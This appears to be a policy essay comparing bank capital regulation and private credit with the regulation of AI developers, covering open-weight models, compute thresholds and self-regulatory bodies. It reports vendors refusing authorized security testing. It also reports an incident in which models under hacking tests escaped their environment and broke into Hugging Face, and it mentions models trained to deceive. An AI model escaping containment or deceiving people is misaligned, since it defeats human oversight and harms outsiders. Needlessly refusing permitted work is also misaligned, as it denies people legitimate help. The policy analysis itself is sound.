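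Capital tests are also a poor measure of the risk that investors will want their money back. In March 2026 the asset manager Stone Ridge told investors in a fund of consumer and small-business loans that it would meet only 11% of their withdrawal requests, according to PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules*. The limit may have protected other lenders, at the investors' expense, by sparing the fund a forced sale of its loans.

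### The 2026 proposals

In 2023 US regulators proposed raising the affected banks' common equity requirements by 16%. A 2024 version would have raised them by 9% at the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither took effect, and on 19 March 2026 regulators proposed a cut instead.

Federal Reserve staff estimated that requirements would fall by 4.8% at the largest and most international banks, 5.2% at most others with at least $100 billion of assets, and 7.8% at smaller ones, as ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reported. These are percentages of the requirement itself, so a 4.8% cut takes a 10% requirement to about 9.5%. The main changes appear in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026):

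- **Company loans.** The risk weight falls from 100% to 95% at all but the largest banks. The largest would use weights that vary with the borrower's creditworthiness.
- **Mortgages.** Weights would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Banks would no longer deduct large holdings of mortgage servicing rights from their capital.
- **Unrealized losses.** Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion of assets would have to count most gains and losses on bonds they might sell, phased in over five years.
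- **The largest banks' surcharge.** It would move in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5 and adjust automatically for economic growth and inflation.

The third change responds to the bank failures of 2023 but only partly fixes the problem, because it doesn't cover bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity. Silicon Valley Bank had most of its losses on those bonds, so under such a rule it would have deducted only about $2 billion from its capital.

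Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed business to nonbanks without making banks much safer. Governor Stephen Miran added that the burden can affect the wider economy by reducing lending (Miran (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Stephen I. Miran*).

Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 plan, cast the Federal Reserve board's only vote against the proposals. In his dissent (Federal Reserve, 2026), he noted that the 4.8% figure includes changes to the stress tests. If a cut in the leverage ratio from November 2025 is also counted, the Tier 1 requirement of the eight largest banks would fall by 6%, or $60 billion.

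In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC also withdrew their 2013 supervisory guidance on leveraged lending. The Federal Reserve, which had issued the guidance with them, did not join the withdrawal. The two agencies called the guidance too restrictive and said it had helped nonbanks take market share from banks. Banks can now set their own limits on loans to heavily indebted companies, subject to general principles of sound lending. If supervision explains much of private credit's growth, as Chernenko and colleagues think, the withdrawal could matter more than the capital proposals.

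The Federal Reserve voted 6–1 on 30 September to finalize its stress test changes, which include averaging each bank's results over two years (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). As of 6 December, the Fed's board was due to vote on the final capital rules on 10 December (Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The final rules may differ from the March proposals.

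### Would the lending come back?

The cuts look too small to bring many ordinary company loans back to banks. Kashyap and colleagues' estimates imply that lowering equity by half a percentage point reduces a bank's lending cost by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, or roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year on the $10 million warehouse loan. Banks would win back only the loans they had lost over a very small difference in price.

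Mortgage lending may respond more to the proposals. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects them to change the economics of the business for banks. The new risk weights and the treatment of servicing rights would both make mortgages more attractive to banks. But lawsuits and stricter supervision also drove banks out of mortgages, and lower risk weights don't change either.

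Banks may also use the freed capital for something other than lending. At $12 of capital per $100 of loans, $60 billion could support $500 billion of new lending, but banks could instead pay it all out to shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) listed share buybacks and dividends alongside lending as possible uses.

Some of the new lending could go to the nonbanks themselves. The proposals would cut the minimum risk weight on securitizations from 20% to 15%, PYMNTS reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, and many bank loans to private credit vehicles qualify for that treatment. Suppose a bank gets this cut and the lower weight on company loans. If nothing else changes in Chernenko and colleagues' comparison, its returns on equity become:

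Loan to a company = 75% × (11.03 − 1.60 − 1.38 − 81% × 5.63) ÷ 19% = 13.8%

Loan to a fund = 75% × (7.18 − 0.01 − 0.20 − 97% × 5.63) ÷ 3% = 37.7%

The company loan gains half a point and the fund loan gains more than eight. Competition might lead banks to pass some of this gain to the funds as cheaper credit, which would help the funds undercut banks on company loans. A bank constrained by its leverage ratio would gain nothing from the lower weights, but regulators have just loosened that ratio for the largest banks. Experts interviewed in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) also expect the lower weights to make financing private credit more attractive. So a policy meant to bring lending back to banks could strengthen the funds that compete with them.

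### Relieve the banks or regulate the nonbanks?

The American Bankers Association and four other bank groups welcomed the proposals as "an important step forward" that would let banks lend more. Srinivasan and Huther had argued more fully against the 2023 plan, writing that banks facing higher requirements shrink instead of raising capital, and that borrowers turn to lenders that may disappear in a downturn or need a rescue. The British evidence supports the claim about banks more clearly than the claim about borrowers.

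Dennis Kelleher, who runs Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, shares the bankers' worry about nonbanks but rejects their remedy. He told American Banker that leaving nonbanks unregulated is no reason to stop regulating banks, and that doing both would be "doubling down on disaster". Barr took the same side in June 2026, arguing for tougher rules on unsafe nonbank practices (*FRB Governor Decries Bank Deregulation and Weakened Supervision*). Barr also warned that deregulation may lift lending and profits for a while but make a crisis more likely later, according to Orrick's *Fed Governor Barr issues warning on bank deregulation and nonbank risks* (2026).

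The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and other private funds, replies that its members don't need bank-style rules because their investors can't withdraw money quickly. That argument is reasonable for a fund with little debt but weak for a hedge fund that renews its borrowing every night, because its lenders can refuse to renew.

Kelleher and Barr have the better argument about safety, but their remedy is harder to carry out. The Federal Reserve can lower a risk weight with one vote, while US regulators have designated no nonbank since 2014. If regulators can't regulate nonbanks, Bowman's approach at least uses a tool they have, but it must bring enough lending back to banks to justify weakening them.

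### What would show that it worked?

Lowering bank capital requirements can raise total risk even if it brings lending back from nonbanks, because it leaves less equity behind every bank loan, including the loans that never moved to nonbanks. In a hypothetical example, banks hold $90 of loans with expected losses of 1.5%, and nonbanks hold $10 with expected losses of 3%, counting the cost of failures and rescues, so total expected losses are $1.65. If a lower requirement brings $2 of loans back to the banks, the total falls only if the loss rate on all $92 of bank loans stays below about 1.53%.

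Researchers would need to find that banks held a larger share of the kinds of loans nonbanks now make to show that lending had returned to banks. Total bank lending would be a misleading measure because it includes loans to private credit funds. The best test would compare how much of the same loan is held by banks whose requirements fell a lot and by banks whose requirements fell little. The new treatment of mortgage servicing rights may allow this test because it reverses the 2012 surprise that Irani and colleagues studied, but only if enough banks still hold large amounts of these rights.

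Bowman said in October 2026 that banks were using the extra room from the leverage ratio cut to hold more Treasuries (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That was a purpose of the cut and may help in another crisis like March 2020, but it doesn't bring lending to companies back to banks.

Showing that risk fell would require evidence on how much equity banks have, how much nonbanks borrow short-term, and how much of that borrowing comes from banks. Bank stress tests cover only part of this. In the June 2026 test, the largest banks' projected capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). But the Federal Reserve writes a new scenario each year, so a smaller fall could reflect a milder scenario, safer banks, or both.

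## Could risk move out of regulated AI developers in the same way?

Risk could move out of regulated AI developers, and most of the ways it could do so already exist. There is much less evidence that regulation has caused anyone to use them. For example, American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, before the US government had its current process for reviewing new models.

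### What stands for the bank and the loan?

Kembery gave an early version of the argument in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). AI rules were based on the assumption that dangerous models would come from a few large companies with huge, visible data centres. Kembery named five developments that could make this assumption false: small models, hidden models, models that others augment, decentralized training and open-weight models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung added in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that firms that modify another company's model can make rules on the original developer ineffective.

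The matches in the table are mostly inferences from the research on banks, because these writers base their cases on precedents other than shadow banking. Williams and colleagues use drugs, aircraft, chemicals and food. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses gun control, and House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators use Huawei's network equipment.

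| In banking | In AI | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| A bank under the Basel rules | A developer that crosses a legal threshold | Kembery describes such rules, but not the likeness to banks |
| A loan | A task that someone does with a model | Inference |
| The cost of more equity | Testing, audits, delayed releases and refused requests | Inference |
| A nonbank | A developer or modifier outside the rules | Kembery and Williams and colleagues describe the gap |
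| A bank's credit line to a fund | A regulated developer's model that another firm builds on | Williams and colleagues describe the dependence |
| Deposit insurance and central bank loans | Nothing comparable | Inference |

The comparison between banks and AI developers is weakest on the reason for regulating them. Governments regulate banks largely because governments insure deposits, while AI rules are mainly meant to prevent harm to outsiders. When a private credit fund's loan goes bad, the first to lose money are investors who chose the risk, but a criminal who uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital harms the hospital and its patients, who did not choose it.

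Moving a dangerous task to an unregulated model doesn't shift its risk to people willing to bear it, and moving a harmless task, such as summarizing customer calls, shifts almost no risk. The number of tasks that move is therefore an even worse measure of risk than the number of loans that left banks.

### Who do the rules cover in late 2026?

Several of the rules use the amount of computing in a training run, measured in arithmetic operations:

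| Rule | Who or what it covers | Open-weight models | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Relief from some paperwork, but not from the extra duties | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Covered | Binding since January 2026 |
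| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same developers as in California | Covered | Binding from January 2027 |
| US pre-release framework | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks | Excluded | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Depends on the company | Voluntary |

The EU's extra duties include testing for serious risks and protecting the model from theft. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York placed its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

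The US framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence.

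Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Conner writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still hadn't published the framework by 13 October, and calls it a de facto licensing system. MacCarthy also thinks it is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses could face export controls.

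Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the September accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

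Because the federal framework excludes open models, whether it applies can depend on how a developer releases a model. In August, MacCarthy pointed out that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, while Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. Meta could therefore have faced a review for the first model and not the second, even if the two were equally dangerous. This resembles regulatory arbitrage, but nothing suggests that Meta chose to release the weights to avoid a review. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

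### Open-weight models and developers abroad

AI users can leave regulated developers only if a model from elsewhere is good enough, just as borrowers can leave a bank only if another lender will serve them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

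Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be more reliable. These comparisons all leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

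A model a few months behind the leading ones is good enough for many business tasks, and may be good enough for some dangerous ones. House investigators cite an American developer's finding in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The investigators also cite public reports that an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial firms.

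These cases show that serious risk already exists outside the American framework, but not that it moved there, because Zhipu and DeepSeek were never covered by it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework depends on developers' cooperation and wasn't designed for companies in rival countries. China has its own rules for both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that these concentrated on matters such as content control and user rights. Chinese developers are a little like the foreign bank branches in Britain, which followed their home country's capital rules.

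The EU AI Act reaches further because it applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. This helps regulate a company that sells access to its model, but it helps much less once someone in Europe has a copy of the model.

The Chinese government could close part of this route itself. It is considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Some Chinese developers have also issued new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

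### Modified models and models below the threshold

Outlook India reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 product on the Kimi model. Williams and colleagues call a firm that builds on another company's model a downstream developer. Such a firm can make the model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident, without paying for the original training.

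This is a problem for rules based on the amount of computing used. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

House investigators say that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. If the job costs $5,000 and a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the money would buy 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, about a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Williams and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be in scope, which is unsurprising given this gap.

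A new model can also fall below a threshold. A common estimate of training computing is:

Operations = 6 × parameters used for each word fragment × word fragments in the training data

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU's compute threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gave V3 a score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it was released in January 2025.

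The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ about 28 months from now. Given the estimate's margin of error, the drop could take from 18 to 43 months, and Kembery warns that progress could stall.

This is drift rather than avoidance. DeepSeek had strong reasons to train with little compute whatever the EU's threshold was, because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. A bank that sold a conduit's expected loss, by contrast, was responding to the exact wording of an accounting rule. Evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of training runs just under a threshold, or developers that changed their plans when a law set one.

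### Models that developers keep for themselves

A company can also use a powerful model without releasing it. Rules that apply at release then have little effect, even though neither the model nor the company has moved. California's law covers some of this risk by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The federal framework is weaker on internal use because, as Axios reported, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, though a company would have to limit its own staff's access to the model during the review.

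The best evidence that internal use can harm outsiders is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though OpenAI had kept their weights closed. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

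An AI company that faces costly rules on release could keep more of its riskiest work in-house, much as bank holding companies made their nonbank subsidiaries more fragile to meet Basel III. The July attack doesn't show that this has happened, because developers test unreleased models even without such rules.

### Has regulation moved anyone?

House investigators found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to Chinese models. The two committees' chairmen had acknowledged similar reasons in July, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). If companies had complained about American rules, the chairmen would have had a strong incentive to blame those rules, but the reasons they gave were commercial.

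Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer for the models, so sales figures would include almost none of this use.

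The timing also counts against regulation as the main cause. Adoption was already growing when the House began investigating it in April 2026, before the executive order, much as money market funds came before Basel I. Regulation could still have sped up adoption later, as it did with several kinds of shadow banking.

If an open model costs a small fraction of a closed one, adding a few percent to the closed model's price for audits won't change many customers' minds. Refusals and delays could matter more. If the government's review delayed every new closed model by the full 30 days and open models kept their pace, a closed model's lead of 93 days would shrink to 63. The real effect should be smaller, since companies can prepare for release during the review and some open developers learn from closed models' public outputs.

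Refusals by commercial AI vendors have already moved some work to open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, says these vendors regularly refuse to help with authorized security testing, even when the tester has written permission to attack a system. It says running open-weight models locally is the only reliable way to do that work. This is one firm's account, and it gives no numbers. The refusals came from the vendors' own policies rather than regulation, but a law that required them would presumably have the same effect.

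Losing security testers is also worrying. Safeguards block requests from both defenders and attackers, which gives both a reason to switch to a model without safeguards. A rule could therefore move very few tasks overall to such models, but many of the dangerous ones.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The nearest thing to a natural experiment began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 1 July.

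Customers who relied on those models had to do without them for 19 days. Some surely switched, though not necessarily to an open model, since they could have used an older Claude model or one from OpenAI or Google. A directive aimed at one AI company should mostly benefit its direct rivals, just as capital rules that singled out some banks in Britain and Germany mostly benefited those banks' direct rivals.

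SemiAnalysis called the two months to 21 August a breakout for open models and credited their improved capability. That period overlaps with the withdrawal, so either the withdrawal or better open models could explain a rise in open-model use over the summer. A better test would compare companies that had relied on the withdrawn models with similar companies that had used other closed models. If only the first group moved to open models after 12 June, the withdrawal was probably the reason.

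Companies that switched to an open model might not switch back. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. A company that had rebuilt its software around an open model in June would have had little reason to undo the work in July. A short interruption could therefore have a lasting effect, as the US cap on deposit rates did.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

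When a bank sells a loan, the buyer has it and the bank doesn't. When someone downloads a model, the developer still has the original and the world has one more copy. Outside use can therefore grow without any fall in the use of regulated models:

Outside use = use that would exist anyway + leakage × use that the rule drives out

Suppose regulated developers handle 100 million tasks a day and outside models handle 30 million. A rule makes the regulated developers give up 5 million tasks, and outside models take up 2 million of them, so leakage is 40%. But the rule accounts for only 2 million of the 32 million tasks that outside models now handle. Attributing all 32 million to the rule would overstate its effect by a factor of 16.

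A private credit fund also has to raise money for every new loan, which limits how fast it can grow. A released model has no such limit, although each user still needs chips to run it. MacCarthy argues that regulators could still act, because many users get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on the large American cloud services. Regulating those services would stop an ordinary company more easily than a determined criminal with their own hardware.

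Regulators can shrink shadow banking after it has grown, as China did, because loans fall due. Released model weights don't expire, and Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them. Mishcon de Reya adds that a developer cannot limit their use or restore safeguards on someone else's machine. Anthropic could disable two hosted models worldwide after the government's directive in June, but if it had already released their weights, it could not have removed other people's copies. Extending regulation late would therefore do less good in AI than in finance.

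Released models remain just as dangerous when they become outdated and less competitive. A model that can find a way into a hospital's network can still do so until the hospital fixes the weakness.

AI is easier to regulate than lending in one respect, because far fewer firms can train a frontier model than can make loans. Training one takes a great many scarce chips. Mishcon de Reya considers chips the only realistic point of control because, unlike software, they are finite and traceable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it the way a frontier company can. If that holds, copying open models spreads today's capabilities without creating many new frontier developers.

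The parallel with shadow banking may not hold completely. House investigators say that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. This links the regulated and unregulated sectors, as bank lending to private credit funds does. But a bank agrees to lend, charges interest and can ask for collateral, while the American developers did not agree to the copying and received only ordinary fees.

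AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can calm a run by lending cash, but no institution can undo the theft of a hospital's patient records. The closest substitute is time to prepare while only the regulated developers have a dangerous capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, closed models have a lead of about six months, which should provide useful warning. The Zhipu model took five months to catch up, and defenders benefit from that time only if they can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

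## What do the banking responses suggest for rules on AI developers?

Banking experience gives good reasons to regulate the largest AI developers as whole firms. It is less helpful for small developers and downloaded models. Regulators can reach many nonbanks through the banks that fund them, but no supplier has comparable influence over someone who already has a copy of a model.

### Regulating the whole developer

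Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that US law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. They point to finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

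Critics object to laws that apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on many tasks when it had more time to answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but was almost certainly trained with too little computing for the bill to cover it.

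Training compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or keep training a model after release. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used in each case, and states could decide differently. A developer near the threshold would then have a reason to restructure its training, much as banks restructured conduits to suit an accounting rule. A law triggered by a model's dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, because it would discourage developers from looking for that behaviour.

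The best argument for covering the whole firm is that risks can combine. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has some of that knowledge. The two together could be dangerous even if neither is alone. Regulators look at a bank's whole balance sheet for the same reason. A firm-wide rule can also cover theft of research secrets, sabotage by staff, and models used only internally.

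Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They expect legislators to update a spending trigger less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A spending trigger would also avoid the problem US regulators had with MetLife, because regulators would not have to prove that a particular company was dangerous.

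### What would a $1 billion trigger miss?

A developer could divide its research among affiliates so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, including the common-control tests in banking regulation. They also think evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

That answer works for two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. It works less well for legally independent firms, because a bank could control a conduit and bear its losses without owning it. An AI company might similarly pay an outside laboratory $900 million to develop a model, supply the chips and take exclusive rights to the result. A test based on share ownership would treat the two as separate, but a test of control and exposure, like the 2010 accounting rule for bank vehicles, would probably count the laboratory's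 spending as the company's.

Others have proposed different triggers. Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Anthropic itself would be covered. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for firms of any size, and let regulators add firms that were plainly structured to evade the rules. The table applies the three triggers to hypothetical firms.

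| Invented firm | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion a year; largest model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Spends $3 billion a year; many small models, none above 5 × 10²⁴ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spends $400 million and earns $100 million a year; one model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
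| Spends $50 million a year; one model at 3 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spends $5,000 to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model | Not covered | Not covered | Not a member, but has separate duties if it deploys the model |

The fourth firm is a follower that spends little on training. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, DeepSeek's V3 training run would have cost about $4.6 million, less than half a percent of the $1 billion trigger. (DeepSeek also paid for staff and experiments, so its total research spending was higher.) Regulators had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from some rules, and its failure shows the danger of assuming that only the largest firms matter.

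If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on leading developers would still be necessary but concede that they might not be enough. They admit they don't have "any very good answer" for the remaining risk. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

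Releasing a model's weights creates a similar gap. The trigger would cover a large company that publishes a model, so a regulator could require tests before publication. But the trigger wouldn't cover the people who download the model afterwards.

### The case for rules on models and uses

A rule on models can cover some of these cases because a model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests stricter requirements for models trained with more compute, alongside rules on how people use AI. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), any useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

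Compute thresholds are reasonable because a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, while nobody can say with confidence what the model will be able to do. Bank regulators faced a similar choice with risk weights, which are crude and open to manipulation. They kept the weights and added a leverage ratio as a check. An AI law could likewise apply to any developer that crosses either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. With thresholds of $1 billion and 10²⁶ operations, the law would cover the first three firms in the table but still miss the last two.

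Rules for firms that modify a model are better based on the effect of the change than on the computing used, since removing safeguards takes little computing. Thomas would require companies that deploy an open-weight model to attest, under penalty, that they haven't weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

Rules on how AI is used reach further than rules on developers, because a hospital has to follow them whichever model it runs. Finance has a similar rule that most firms need a regulator's authorisation before they provide a financial service (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that laws limited to large developers may miss capable agents that smaller companies build or deploy.

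Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered in early 2025, as a warning about rules on uses of AI. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The example is a better argument against vague definitions than against all rules on uses. A rule for AI that controls a power grid, for instance, would affect far fewer people.

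Their other objection is harder to answer. Users can't detect or fix a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also gives a hypothetical example in which AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might have little duty to prevent them.

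### Permanent supervisors

Supervisors monitor large banks all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills proposed similar oversight for AI, by supervisors with powers to delay or reverse a model's release.

Close supervision would suit AI in some ways. There are few leading developers, so the cost would be manageable, and supervisors who can ask for any document are harder to game than a fixed test. But supervisors were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, and people who work closely with a company can come to share its outlook. If Chernenko and colleagues are right that supervision pushed risky company loans out of banks, supervising leading AI developers closely could push some AI work out of those companies too.

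### A FINRA for AI

The idea with the most momentum in Washington is a body for AI like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. The brokers fund it and the SEC supervises it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering one under the SEC. Senator Dave McCormick also supports the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In September, OpenAI said it was working with other leading companies on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

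Most leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on risk. But the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, as Lawfare points out. Thomas's design would add all three. Most board members would be independent, and the supervising agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. A charge on computing providers would fund the body, which might need to pay engineers about $1 million a year.

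The Cato Institute expects a private self-regulatory body to turn gradually into a federal agency in all but name. A 1934 law left US stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, but Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975 after self-regulation fell short. The Constitution also makes federal control more likely, because Congress can't give a private body coercive power without public supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court found at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

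An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same limit, and each extra review would reduce the speed that is meant to justify having such a body. Cato would instead create several specialist bodies under existing agencies, perhaps one for cyber risks and one for biological risks. Coercive decisions would stay with federal agencies or take effect only after an agency had reviewed them.

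Cato accepts that developers might then look for the most lenient body. US banking had this problem, for example when the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the lenient Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007.

Private testers could create the same problem. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and developers choose among licensed private regulators. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top ratings proved badly wrong. To address this, Hadfield would have the government license the private regulators and check their results. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

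A self-regulatory body also needs a way to bring in firms that would rather stay out. Banks accept regulation partly because they get deposit insurance and access to central bank loans. Under Ball's proposal, AI developers that chose private oversight would instead get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That might attract a large company with a lot to lose, but it would be worth little to a foreign developer that American courts can't reach. Steele (2026) concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that self-regulation could be part of the answer for AI but never all of it.

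### Reaching outsiders through their suppliers

Bank supervisors can affect a private credit fund without regulating it by limiting what banks lend to it or requiring more capital against those loans. AI developers and users also depend on a few kinds of supplier:

| Supplier | What a rule could require | Where its influence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Refuse to run unapproved models and report very large training runs | When the customer uses its own chips or a foreign cloud |
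| Company that sells access to a model | Detect and close abusive accounts | When someone has already copied the model's abilities |
| Website that hosts model weights | Refuse to host unapproved models | Once people have downloaded them |
| Chip maker | Check buyers and build in location tracking | After the sale, unless the tracking works |

Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign closed model until the self-regulatory body had certified the US version. For open-weight models, the government could keep a list of approved ones and test them at public expense. Thomas expects this to work better on businesses than on determined individuals.

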